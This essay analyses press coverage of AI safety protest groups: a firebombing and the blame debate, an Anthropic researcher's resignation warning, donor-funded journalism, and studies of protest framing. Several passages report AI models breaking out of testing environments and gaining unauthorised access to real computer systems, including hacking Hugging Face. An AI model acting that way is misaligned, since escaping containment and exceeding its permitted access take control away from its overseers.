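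The philosopher and historian Émile Torres, who knew Kirchner, similarly told The Atlantic, in remarks Futurism repeated, of having worried about violence from people in AI safety. When the stakes are this high, even someone committed to nonviolence may start to think that "maybe any measure might be justifiable." But Torres said rhetoric about these stakes is everywhere in Silicon Valley. That spreads the responsibility further than Weiss-Blatt does, since people can also hear from the heads of AI companies that AI might end the world.

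To have a reason to attack an executive, someone who believes that AI may kill everyone must also believe that the attack would make the catastrophe less likely and that nothing peaceful would work as well. Most of the movement rejects both of these further beliefs. Sherman told Kirchner that violence "would fail miserably", with terrible consequences for the movement, and it's hard to see how the death of one chief executive would stop several rich companies in more than one country. However, PauseAI concedes part of Weiss-Blatt's argument through its strict rules about signs, since it would have no need to ban pictures of blood if it thought words had no effect on unstable people.

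Lubrano warned Goldman that it is easy to conflate everyone who tries to raise awareness of AI's dangers. He said the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns, so dismissing today's groups could feed the resentment that produces attacks. Sizemore thought peaceful organising mattered even more after the firebombing, "to give people something other than violence to do". If she and Lubrano are right, a city with an active protest group should see less violence than one where frightened people stay at home and talk in a chatroom. Weiss-Blatt's view suggests the city with the protest group would see more violence, at least if the group talks about doom.

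Moreno-Gama's history can support either side. He joined PauseAI's server as a teenager, and eWeek reported that his tone hardened over the next two years, which is consistent with the rhetoric influencing him. But his question on Stop AI's forum suggests that he was already thinking about violence when he arrived there. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported that he had also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of an AI podcast. He meant Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, and that example came from outside the AI safety movement. Moreno-Gama's lawyers blame psychosis, but Weiss-Blatt's explanation could still be right, because frightening ideas may affect people who are ill the most.

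A trial could produce a dated record of what he read, whom he talked to and when he fell ill. If he planned to hurt somebody before he took an interest in AI, the rhetoric probably only gave him a target. If he made the plan after months of messages about extinction and before any sign of illness, Weiss-Blatt's argument would be much stronger, though the evidence would still cover only one person.

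One attack says surprisingly little about a whole movement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 100,000 people like PauseAI's supporters would attack someone in a given year without any talk of doom, and that the talk doubles the rate to 2 in 100,000. Among 20,000 supporters, the expected number of attackers is 0.2 a year without the effect and 0.4 with it. If attacks are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in a year is:

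without the effect: 1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.18

with the effect: 1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.33

An attack is therefore about 1.8 times as likely if the rhetoric doubles the risk as it is if the rhetoric has no effect. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after an attack, be about 65% confident that the rhetoric has an effect, which falls short of proof. A year without an attack would be even weaker evidence. Researchers would need data from many years or many movements, and would have to compare people who heard about extinction with people who were just as angry about AI for other reasons.

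Some violence already fits the second group. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, discusses the firebombing alongside an attack in Indianapolis four days earlier. Somebody fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had supported a data centre in his district. If the data centre was the motive, the shooting arose from a local dispute rather than from fear of superintelligence.

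Even good evidence about causes would not settle who is to blame. Weiss-Blatt asks how long "the people fueling AI panic" expect to avoid responsibility, but their responsibility depends partly on whether their warnings are right. A doctor who warns a town about a real epidemic is not responsible in the same way as someone who invents one, even if each warning leads somebody to attack a laboratory. Both could still choose their words carefully, and Reichstadter's sentence about bullets was indefensible whatever one believes about AI.

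### Who approves of violence online?

Opponents can also judge a movement by strangers who cheer for an attack. *You can't trust violence* says that people online have called for violence against AI companies for several years, but that those who worry about extinction have solidly opposed it. Some of the calls are taunts, claiming that anyone who truly believed AI could kill everyone would be bombing AI companies. The writer belongs to the movement and gives an impression rather than a count, so the claim should be treated with some caution.

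It is still plausible. People who want governments to agree to a pause have a lot to lose from a firebombing, as Elmore found when she landed in Washington. Somebody who hates billionaires or fears for their job has less to lose, and can admire a man like Mangione without having any opinion about superintelligence. The readers' comments under Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article show that people can be hostile to AI or its owners and also have contempt for those who march about extinction. Neither of the following readers endorsed an attack. One wanted AI reined in, but not for the reasons Stop AI gives. This reader expected it to kill a lot of people by using up resources and poisoning public institutions. Another called the activists "dolts".

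A researcher could test the claim by sampling approving comments on sites such as Instagram and Reddit and recording whether each one cites extinction, jobs, wealth or no reason. Until someone does this, a reporter who presents a few of these comments as the views of the AI safety movement is guessing about who wrote them.

### Did the suspicion last?

The attack did not permanently change how reporters covered the peaceful groups. Some of the language was still harsh, as in Futurism's August 2026 headline about the student occupation in Washington, which described protesters as "storming" an OpenAI office. But that autumn, IBTimes UK and Anadolu led their reports on PauseAI with the fears about AI. By then the companies' own staff were issuing equally stark warnings, which made it harder to present such beliefs as a sign that something was wrong with the protesters.

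In December, Pho even reversed the question from April, asking in an article on Elliot Callender's hunger strike why people who expect an apocalypse take so little drastic action.

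## When are protesters portrayed as credible early warners?

The most widely read warning of autumn 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that he made the announcement in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI's volunteers had been saying similar things to much smaller audiences outside company offices since 2023. Reporters had some good reasons to trust Coxon more, and some weaker ones.

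### Whistle-blowers, insiders and protesters

A whistle-blower discloses something that outsiders couldn't find out, usually evidence of wrongdoing. If an employee leaks a safety test that the company has hidden, reporters can check the claim against the document. An insider who resigns and issues a warning may disclose nothing new, and is asking people to trust their judgement because they have seen the work up close. Outside protesters rely on public information. Reporters can check that too, but have no special reason to quote a protester rather than a professor.

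Some outlets called Coxon a whistle-blower, although he had resigned without exposing any wrongdoing. Madison Mills (2026) interviewed him for Axios the next day in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what would come later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Kanchwala used the same label in India, in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Editors also put different headlines on the Associated Press report. MPR News chose a factual one, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). According to the full headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he quit "in alarm at what he saw", but the report contains his opinions and forecasts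 rather than anything specific that he saw.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported a reply to Coxon from Evan Hubinger, who kept his job leading Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Hubinger said that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent systems. His reply was the nearest thing to a disclosure, since he was in a position to know what protesters could only have guessed.

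Coxon also gained credibility from what he had given up. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This partly answers the sceptics in the Associated Press report who think AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem all-powerful. But the sacrifice was smaller than the Axios headline suggests, because he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, had never owned the shares, and still held equity in OpenAI.

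Protesters have made sacrifices too, and reporters tend to treat these as personal stories. Huck profiled Laiba Rehman, who has put her astrophysics degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon quit. She thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years, and said she cries about it a few times a week. The profile is warm and begins with her loss of religious faith and her wish to cure death. A few paragraphs later, the writer says "Forget killer robots" and turns to job losses.

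In both cases, giving something up is evidence only of sincerity. Coxon's experience is a better reason to listen to him, but only on some questions. Somebody who trains models for a living should be a good judge of how fast they are improving, but has no obvious advantage in judging whether governments will act in time.

### Borrowed authority

Protesters know that they lack this kind of standing, and PauseAI tells its members to defer to experts. Both PauseAI and Stop AI rely on people whom reporters already trust. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe as 10% to 20%. Stop AI's members often cite 20%, so they seem to have picked the top of his range.

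Company leaders are even more useful to protesters, because a company can't easily dismiss its own chief executive. During the 2025 hunger strikes, The Telegraph reminded readers that Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman had signed a statement about extinction. A year later, Elliot Callender could cite Anthropic's share prospectus. IBTimes UK went furthest, putting Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction in the headline of a report on PauseAI's Downing Street protest.

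When a story about a protest cites someone's estimate, readers may think that person supports the protest. Hubinger gave his estimate while continuing to work at Anthropic, so he evidently doesn't think it obliges him to leave, and he may not support the pause that the Downing Street protesters wanted. A careful reporter would mention this in the same paragraph as the estimate.

A protester's career can also make them more credible. During the hunger strikes, The San Francisco Standard called Michaël Trazzi a former AI researcher and Guido Reichstadter an activist, although the two men had similar fears. Trazzi's background suggests that he can follow the technical arguments, but he wasn't an insider at Google DeepMind, where he was protesting.

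Trazzi also said that some DeepMind employees had privately supported his protest, which readers had no way to check. In September 2026, however, two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon on X under their own names, and Benton called his account "broadly accurate". The blogger paddo reported that Dario Amodei then wrote that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but set out how Anthropic would go on developing AI. Paddo concluded that the disagreement had never been about the facts. That goes too far, because people who share a fear can still disagree about whether safety research will succeed in time, which is partly a question of fact.

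### Why did Coxon's warning spread so far?

Lichtenberg pointed out in Fortune that more senior people had been giving similar warnings for three years. The table uses his figures, except the last count, which is paddo's. A dash means he gave no figure.

| Date | Who | What they said or did | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google to speak freely about risk | – |
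| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist | Resigned amid disputes over safety | – |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI company employees | Asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI | – |
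| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | "Gambling with our lives" | More than 100 million within days; 169 million by 13 September |

Coxon's thread had about 28 times as many views as Leike's post, though X can count several views from the same person.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had changed more than the message. He argues that anger about data centres had widened the Overton window, the range of positions that politicians can safely hold. Several polls found that opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. There was no such backlash when Hinton left Google, and his warning "had to work entirely on its own persuasive merits".

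The July letter counts against this explanation. Most Americans already opposed data centres by then, and the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, who had far more authority than Coxon. Yet by Lichtenberg's own account, the letter did not set off a comparable political response. The polls also measured worries about electricity and local building, which people can have without believing that AI will kill everyone. And because the polls were American, they can't explain why tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's campaign in Britain within days.

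The message had also changed more than Lichtenberg acknowledges. He calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but Leike complained about one employer's priorities. Coxon named two companies and said their own staff thought AI could kill everyone by a certain date. Sharma's reference to "peril" was vaguer. A letter about "deliberately pacing" development is also much harder to repeat to a friend than an accusation of gambling with people's lives.

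Coxon's accusation was easier to believe because of events that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The Associated Press mentioned this in the third paragraph of its report on Coxon. Hinton had no comparable incidents to cite in 2023. Coxon also had a senior colleague who publicly agreed within hours and gave a numerical estimate, which Leike and Sharma did not.

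Luck may also have mattered. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. A cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts share a post first, and can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. If a cascade occurred in September, the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was more right than Sharma.

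Public readiness probably helped, but the rogue models and the colleagues' replies seem at least as important. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by checking whether interest in Coxon rose more in places with a data-centre dispute than elsewhere.

### Did 2026 make protesters respectable?

The protesters' ideas gained support before Coxon resigned. On 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay about recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The essay backed a pause, provided several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. That is close to the promise Trazzi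 had fasted for, and to what the Stop the AI Race marchers had asked Anthropic for in March.

Nolan didn't mention the marchers. She was more interested in Anthropic's motives, because the company had filed for a share offering the week before and had just reached a valuation of $965 billion. Protesters have no product to sell, which makes them more credible than the companies in this one respect.

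Politicians took up similar demands in September. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which combines the aims of PauseAI and Stop AI. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. This doesn't prove that the activists persuaded them, and Sanders was responding to Coxon. The fear also reached the financial news later that month, when a Fortune headline about Anthropic's leaked prospectus listed losses, growth and "a fear that AI could end humanity".

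In Hallin's terms, the claim that AI might kill everyone had entered legitimate controversy, at least in outlets like these, but the protesters had made less progress. The Associated Press report on Coxon described Sanders's plan for a pause and sought comment from both companies, but quoted nobody from a group that had campaigned for a pause since 2023. Lichtenberg's history of AI warnings covers researchers, effective altruists and politicians, but not the protesters. Reporters contacted PauseAI mainly for stories about the group itself, as when Foot interviewed Joseph Miller about its new members.

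Few news reports explicitly say that the protesters were right. TechSpot came close in November when it called worries about recursive self-improvement understandable. Anadolu let marchers explain themselves but did not endorse their conclusions, as one would expect from a news agency.

Some coverage was still dismissive after Coxon's resignation, including Leslie Eastman's "Manufactured AI Panic" and a video about "The Doomer Hoax" in which Jensen Huang appeared. Lichtenberg took the warning seriously, but Fortune's headline disrespectfully called it an "AI doomer moment".

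### Were the protesters prescient?

A reporter who calls the protesters prescient should say which of their many warnings came true, because it is easy to remember only the ones that did.

Two of the protesters' general warnings have held up fairly well. The first was that companies would lose control of their systems. The summer's incidents fit this on a small scale, since AI models entered real computer systems without authorisation and the companies paused some of their testing. The incidents don't show that a model could escape for good or kill anyone. The second warning was that competition would weaken safety promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central commitment never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually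 help anyone". Nolan also gave the company's defence that it was responding pragmatically to changed conditions. But this is the pressure that protesters had described, and it is why many of them ask for a joint pause.

Stop AI's early warning about model size has failed, because companies have trained dozens of models far above the limit on its original website without causing the catastrophe it predicted. PauseAI also proposed a limit, at the level of GPT-4, but offered it as a precaution and did not predict a catastrophe at that point.

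Other warnings remain unresolved. Trazzi said in 2025 that AI would more likely than not improve itself without human oversight before 2030. Anthropic's figures on code suggest movement in that direction, but Favaro and Clark wrote that AI had not yet reached that point. Rehman said that AI *could* cause extinction within two years, so humanity's survival to late 2028 would not prove her wrong.

Even Hubinger's number will be hard to check. Suppose somebody is undecided in September 2026 between two views, that the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 10% and that it is zero. If humanity survives the decade, their confidence in the 10% view should fall from 50% to

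(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

or 47%, which is barely a change. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to print that the protesters were right. For now, the best evidence about such estimates comes from smaller events, such as whether models keep getting past the controls that people put on them.

Most of the protesters' warnings came from researchers who had published them years before, so it is more accurate to call PauseAI's volunteers early than prescient. They treated the warnings as a reason to protest outside an office when few other people did.

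### Do donors shape the sympathetic coverage?

Some critics say that alarming stories about AI appear because donors pay for them. They usually point to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains reporters and pays their salaries while they work at news outlets. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months and then spend nine at an outlet, mostly on salaries of $75,000 to $120,000. The partner newsrooms include Fortune and The San Francisco Standard, which have both covered the protesters. The Verge, which reported on the 2025 hunger strikes, has also had several fellows, though nobody seems to have shown that any of them worked on protest stories.

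The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has received about $26 million since 2022, according to its entry in Manifund's grants database. About 89% came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, gave about 1%.

The dispute became public in late 2025. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News had reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. Tani (2025) reported in Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI privately complained to NBC about who had paid for the story, and that NBC quietly added a disclosure. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that the centre keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work and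 never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He accused OpenAI of attacking the reporting without addressing its findings.

Critics answer that Tarbell has influence before any article is written. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, whose subtitle calls AI doom "an increasingly lucrative influence operation", covers the centre's grants for individual articles, which average more than $7,600 each. According to Dossier, an independent panel scores the applications, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. The article argues that whoever chooses which pitches to fund is exercising editorial power. Stephen Downes made the same point about the choice of fellows.

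Crosson and these critics are talking about different kinds of bias. A firewall protects against description bias by keeping donors away from the wording of a story, but it does little about the selection bias the critics allege. Even if every funded article were accurate, readers could still see more stories about AI's dangers than they would have without the money.

Tarbell's recruitment gives the critics some support. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, told potential applicants that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", which sounds more like a campaigner's job. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the centre says it selects for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Even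 if it does, advertising on a forum where many readers already fear AI will tilt the pool of applicants towards people who share that fear.

The Washington Examiner also reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. Its examples include deepfakes, cheating, energy use and chatbots that might encourage eating disorders, but many reporters without donor funding also cover these topics. The review doesn't compare the fellows with anyone else. A better review would compare how often a fellow and a colleague on the same beat at the same outlet wrote about extinction over the same months.

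Transformer offers a small test of whether donors are buying flattering coverage of protesters, because it belongs to the Tarbell Center and covers the protests. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and says that funders have no say in its stories. It also states the publication's belief that AI could soon reshape society and might pose serious risks. Transformer's report on the San Francisco march of March 2026 gave a lower range for the turnout than Futurism did, and dwelt on the marchers' baffling signs. But it criticised the movement for failing to attract ordinary people rather than for fearing AI, so the report was still compatible with the donors' views.

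Donors' interests can also differ from the protesters'. In November 2026, 凤凰网's *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026) (roughly, "New York Times AI columnist reportedly funded by Anthropic investor") relayed a report from the website ZeroHedge about the writer Jasmine Sun, who had received $50,000 through a residency at Omidyar Network, which owns shares in Anthropic. The Times did not disclose this when it ran her essay on what Anthropic's employees believe. There is no direct evidence that the investor influenced the essay. Crosson said that Tarbell had paid for a different article of Sun's, about data centres, which disclosed the grant. An investor in Anthropic gains if readers see it as a company full of worried, responsible people, while the hunger strikers outside its door want it to stop work. Such funding might therefore favour insiders like Coxon's former colleagues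 over the protesters.

AI companies fund journalism too. *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism and says it has given newsrooms $25 million in cash in the last few years. That is similar to the total Tarbell has received since 2022. Tarbell has pledged to spend another $10 million by the end of 2027, starting with $480,000 for a podcast at the public broadcaster NPR, according to Editor and Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*.

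Tani thought that Tarbell's fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but that editors should think carefully before taking reporters paid by a group with a point of view. Semafor itself had briefly taken one. An expert on nonprofit media ethics declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

The biggest change in 2026 can be explained without this money. Coxon published his warning himself, and it had more than 100 million views before most newsrooms could commission a story. Axios ran the first interview about his shares even though OpenAI helps pay for its expansion into new cities (Axios, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026).

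## Does the framing of a protest change what audiences think?

Donors who pay for AI journalism and activists who court reporters both assume that coverage changes minds. Social scientists have tested the assumption on other protests, mostly by showing people different versions of a news report and then questioning them. Writers who cite these experiments often run together four different effects that coverage might have:

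- People learn that a protest happened.
- They like or dislike the protesters.
- They worry more or less about the issue, in this case AI.
- They support or oppose a policy, such as a pause.

One effect can occur without the others. Someone who saw the clip of the subpoena for Sam Altman may have learned that Stop AI exists and disliked the interruption without changing their views on AI.

### Reports that side with the authorities

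McLeod and Detenber (1999), in *Framing effects of television news coverage of social protest*, tested whether the protest paradigm affects viewers. They made three versions of a television story about an anarchist protest, which differed in how strongly they supported the status quo. Viewers of the versions that supported it more strongly were more critical of the protesters, identified with them less and were less willing to defend their right to express themselves. These viewers were also less critical of the police, and thought the protest less effective, less popular and less newsworthy.

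The effects were small. Teresa (2022), in *Effects of Mass Media Framing of Protest Movements*, lists 212 participants and a correlation of r = 0.133. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in people's answers that goes with the version they saw:

0.133² ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8%

For a 2007 experiment by Detenber and colleagues with 256 participants, Teresa gives r = 0.047, or about 0.2%.

Teresa's own average across 29 studies is much higher, at 0.352, but it is a poor guide to effects on audiences. Of the 37 results behind it, 31 come from analyses of news content and only six from surveys or experiments with people. One of the 31, Wouters's study of which Brussels protests reached the evening news, has a sample of 4,582 protests, not people. The six results from people average 0.299, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.142 to 0.457. These six also vary far more than chance would explain,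 which makes any single average hard to interpret.

Researchers have since run a similar test with written articles about racial justice protests. Readers supported the protesters more when an article presented the protest as a debate over an issue than when it focused on riots or confrontation. But readers' existing support for the movement mattered more than the framing.

### What politicians and the public respond to

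Protesters control part of what a camera shows. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that they influence people in power by displaying worthiness (roughly, dignified behaviour), unity, numbers and commitment. Wouters and Walgrave tested this in 2017 by showing Belgian politicians television news items about an asylum demonstration, edited to vary the four qualities. Teresa reports a sample of 269 and an effect of r = 0.400, three times the effect for McLeod and Detenber.

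Numbers and unity affected how important the politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do about it. Worthiness affected only their position, and commitment affected only how important they thought the issue was. The results were similar for politicians on the left and the right.

Ordinary citizens responded somewhat differently in *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (Wouters, 2019), which used the same kind of edited news item and added diversity to Tilly's list. Wouters then repeated the experiment in the United States with a Black Lives Matter protest against police brutality. In both experiments, people were more supportive when the protesters were diverse, behaved well and acted together. Crowd size and commitment did not have a consistent effect, and people's earlier views had a strong effect throughout.

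If these results apply to AI, PauseAI's announcements of record turnouts may do more to impress politicians than the public. Transformer described the marchers in San Francisco in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white, which may have hurt the march more with viewers than its small size did. PauseAI's rules on conduct and consistent messages look sensible for both audiences. Hunger strikes are harder to judge, partly because neither experiment tested one. Fasting for 30 days shows extraordinary commitment, but viewers may also take it as a sign that something is wrong with the person.

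### The trade-off between attention and support

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on protests that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020). People who learned of such tactics consistently supported the movement less, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less.

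In an early version of the research, participants read about a fictional animal rights group called Free the Vulnerable. Average support for the group was 3.07 when its members marched peacefully and 2.60 when they broke the law, for instance by entering a testing laboratory. Support was almost the same, at 2.62, when the lawbreaking was more extreme.

The researchers found that observers thought the tactics immoral, and so felt less emotional connection with the movement, identified with it less and supported it less. Sympathisers reacted this way too. According to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, conservatives were less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals turned against demonstrators who held up carloads of Trump supporters. The anti-Trump protest even made study participants more willing to support Trump.

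Activists don't seem to expect this. In a pilot study, Feinberg and colleagues questioned 121 of them, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, which they thought would win popular support. Guido Reichstadter, defending the Stop AI blockades, told KQED only that they had gained attention. The researchers agree that extreme tactics attract attention, and suggest that a new movement might use them to get noticed and then turn to milder ones. They also think that signs explaining the urgency of the cause could soften the reaction.

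Some of Stop AI's actions may have been too mild to produce the full effect. Chaining the doors of a closed office inconveniences far fewer people than blocking a highway. But a reader who learns only that a jury convicted a protester of interfering with a business may imagine something worse, so coverage of an action can influence opinion as much as the action itself.

James Ozden, who founded the protest research group Social Change Lab, objected that an experiment guarantees that every participant hears about the protest they are assigned to (*Feinberg et al., 2020*). Outside the laboratory, many more people hear about a radical act than about a moderate one. A radical act could therefore do more good overall even if it does less good per viewer.

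### A worked example

Whether Ozden is right about a particular stunt depends on its audience and on how many people it persuades and puts off. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a stunt reaches 1,000,000 people and a sober report on a protest reaches 50,000. The report persuades 5% of its readers to support a pause, and 1% stop supporting one. Its net effect is:

50,000 × (0.05 − 0.01) = +2,000 supporters

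The stunt persuades 2% of its viewers. The table shows what happens as the share it puts off grows.

| Share put off by the stunt | Net effect of the stunt | Net effect of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +10,000 | +2,000 |
| 1.8% | +2,000 | +2,000 |
| 3% | −10,000 | +2,000 |

Because the stunt reaches 20 times as many people, it needs to persuade a net 0.2% of its viewers to match the report. But if it puts off more people than it persuades, a larger audience increases the harm. Nobody has measured these percentages for an AI protest, and a change of about one percentage point is enough to reverse the result.

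The answer also depends on which outcome the organisers care about. Suppose one in 10,000 viewers of the stunt volunteers for the group, compared with one in 1,000 readers of the report. The stunt then brings in 100 volunteers and the report 50, but in the last row of the table, the stunt leaves the group with 12,000 fewer supporters among the public than the report does. A group with too few people to hold a protest might accept that, but one trying to pass a law probably shouldn't.

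Activists can't take the missing percentages directly from Feinberg and colleagues, because an experiment that compares an extreme protest with a moderate one shows only which is better per viewer. The calculation needs a comparison with people who saw no protest, and it needs to count how long the effects last. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal rights protests could harm attitudes in the short term, but it pointed to the group's later research, in which the backlash faded. The gains from a sober report might fade too.

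### Can a radical group help a moderate one?

A blockade that makes people dislike the group responsible may also change how they see others in the same movement. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. It is positive if moderate groups gain support, perhaps because they look reasonable by comparison, and negative if they share the blame. PauseAI clearly fears the negative kind, since it was quick to say after the lockdown at OpenAI that Stop AI was a separate organisation. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that the lockdown raised questions about the pitfalls of activism when some campaigners wanted to borrow from the climate movement.

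Several experiments have found that radical flanks have a positive effect. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* summarises two in which participants read about a main group and a flank group. In one, 455 Americans read a fake newspaper article about Green Uintah and Stop Fracking, two groups that wanted to ban fracking in a Utah county. The article described either nonviolent protest, a radical flank or violence. In the other, people identified more with the main group when the flank was radical than when both groups were nonviolent, and the moderates gained more than the radicals lost.

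For *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people on animal rights and climate change. Radical tactics by one faction increased support for the moderate faction, but a radical agenda alone did not. If the same holds for AI protests, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would do little for PauseAI, and any benefit would have to come from the blockades. The findings are compatible with those of *The activist's dilemma*, which Willer and Feinberg also worked on, because a radical act can reduce support for the group that commits it while increasing support for more moderate groups.

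British and American researchers looked for the effect in a real campaign, in a study published in *Nature Sustainability* in October 2024. They surveyed the British public before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to identify with Friends of the Earth. The study was not a randomised experiment, so other news that month could have contributed. The researchers also saw signs of polarisation, as support for climate policies tended to fall among people who had identified least with a moderate climate group.

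These findings are hard to apply to AI protests because an audience can compare two groups only if it has heard of both and can tell them apart. The experimenters described both groups to their participants, and 87% of the people in the British survey had heard of Just Stop Oil before the M25 campaign began. Far fewer people are likely to have heard of Stop AI, and some reports confuse it with PauseAI. People could therefore easily blame PauseAI for a Stop AI blockade without seeing PauseAI as the more moderate group.

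### What researchers have tested on AI audiences

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how audiences react to coverage of AI protests, to hunger strikes outside AI companies or to the label "doomer". The closest studies test messages about AI itself.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports testing messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. This is a problem for protesters whose main message is extinction. But the test predates the warnings and rogue-model incidents of 2026, and a message that mobilises people about jobs may not lead them to support a pause.

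The research firm Engagious (2026) ran dial tests in August 2026, in which people continuously register their reactions as they listen. In the first round, listeners heard an argument that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second round instead used a simple account of the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which had a "sizable persuasive effect". The incident was also becoming better known between the rounds, which may have contributed to the difference. Still, the results suggest that quoting chief executives may help protesters persuade only part of the public.

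Longer explanations seem able to change people's estimates of the existential risk from AI, at least for a while. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of the risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%, with the smallest changes among people who already knew the most about the subject. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But these people had chosen to attend an event on AI risk and their estimates were already high, so they were not typical of people who briefly see a picture of a march online.

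*Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Participants judged for themselves how much they had changed, so they may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

Research on climate and racial justice protests offers a partial guide to AI protests. Hostile reports will probably make people like AI protesters somewhat less, and well-behaved, varied crowds will probably do better than disorderly ones. It is much less certain that disliking the protesters will make people worry less about AI. The psychologist Martijn van Zomeren told Stanford Social Innovation Review that even the findings of Feinberg and colleagues still need research in other cultural and political contexts.

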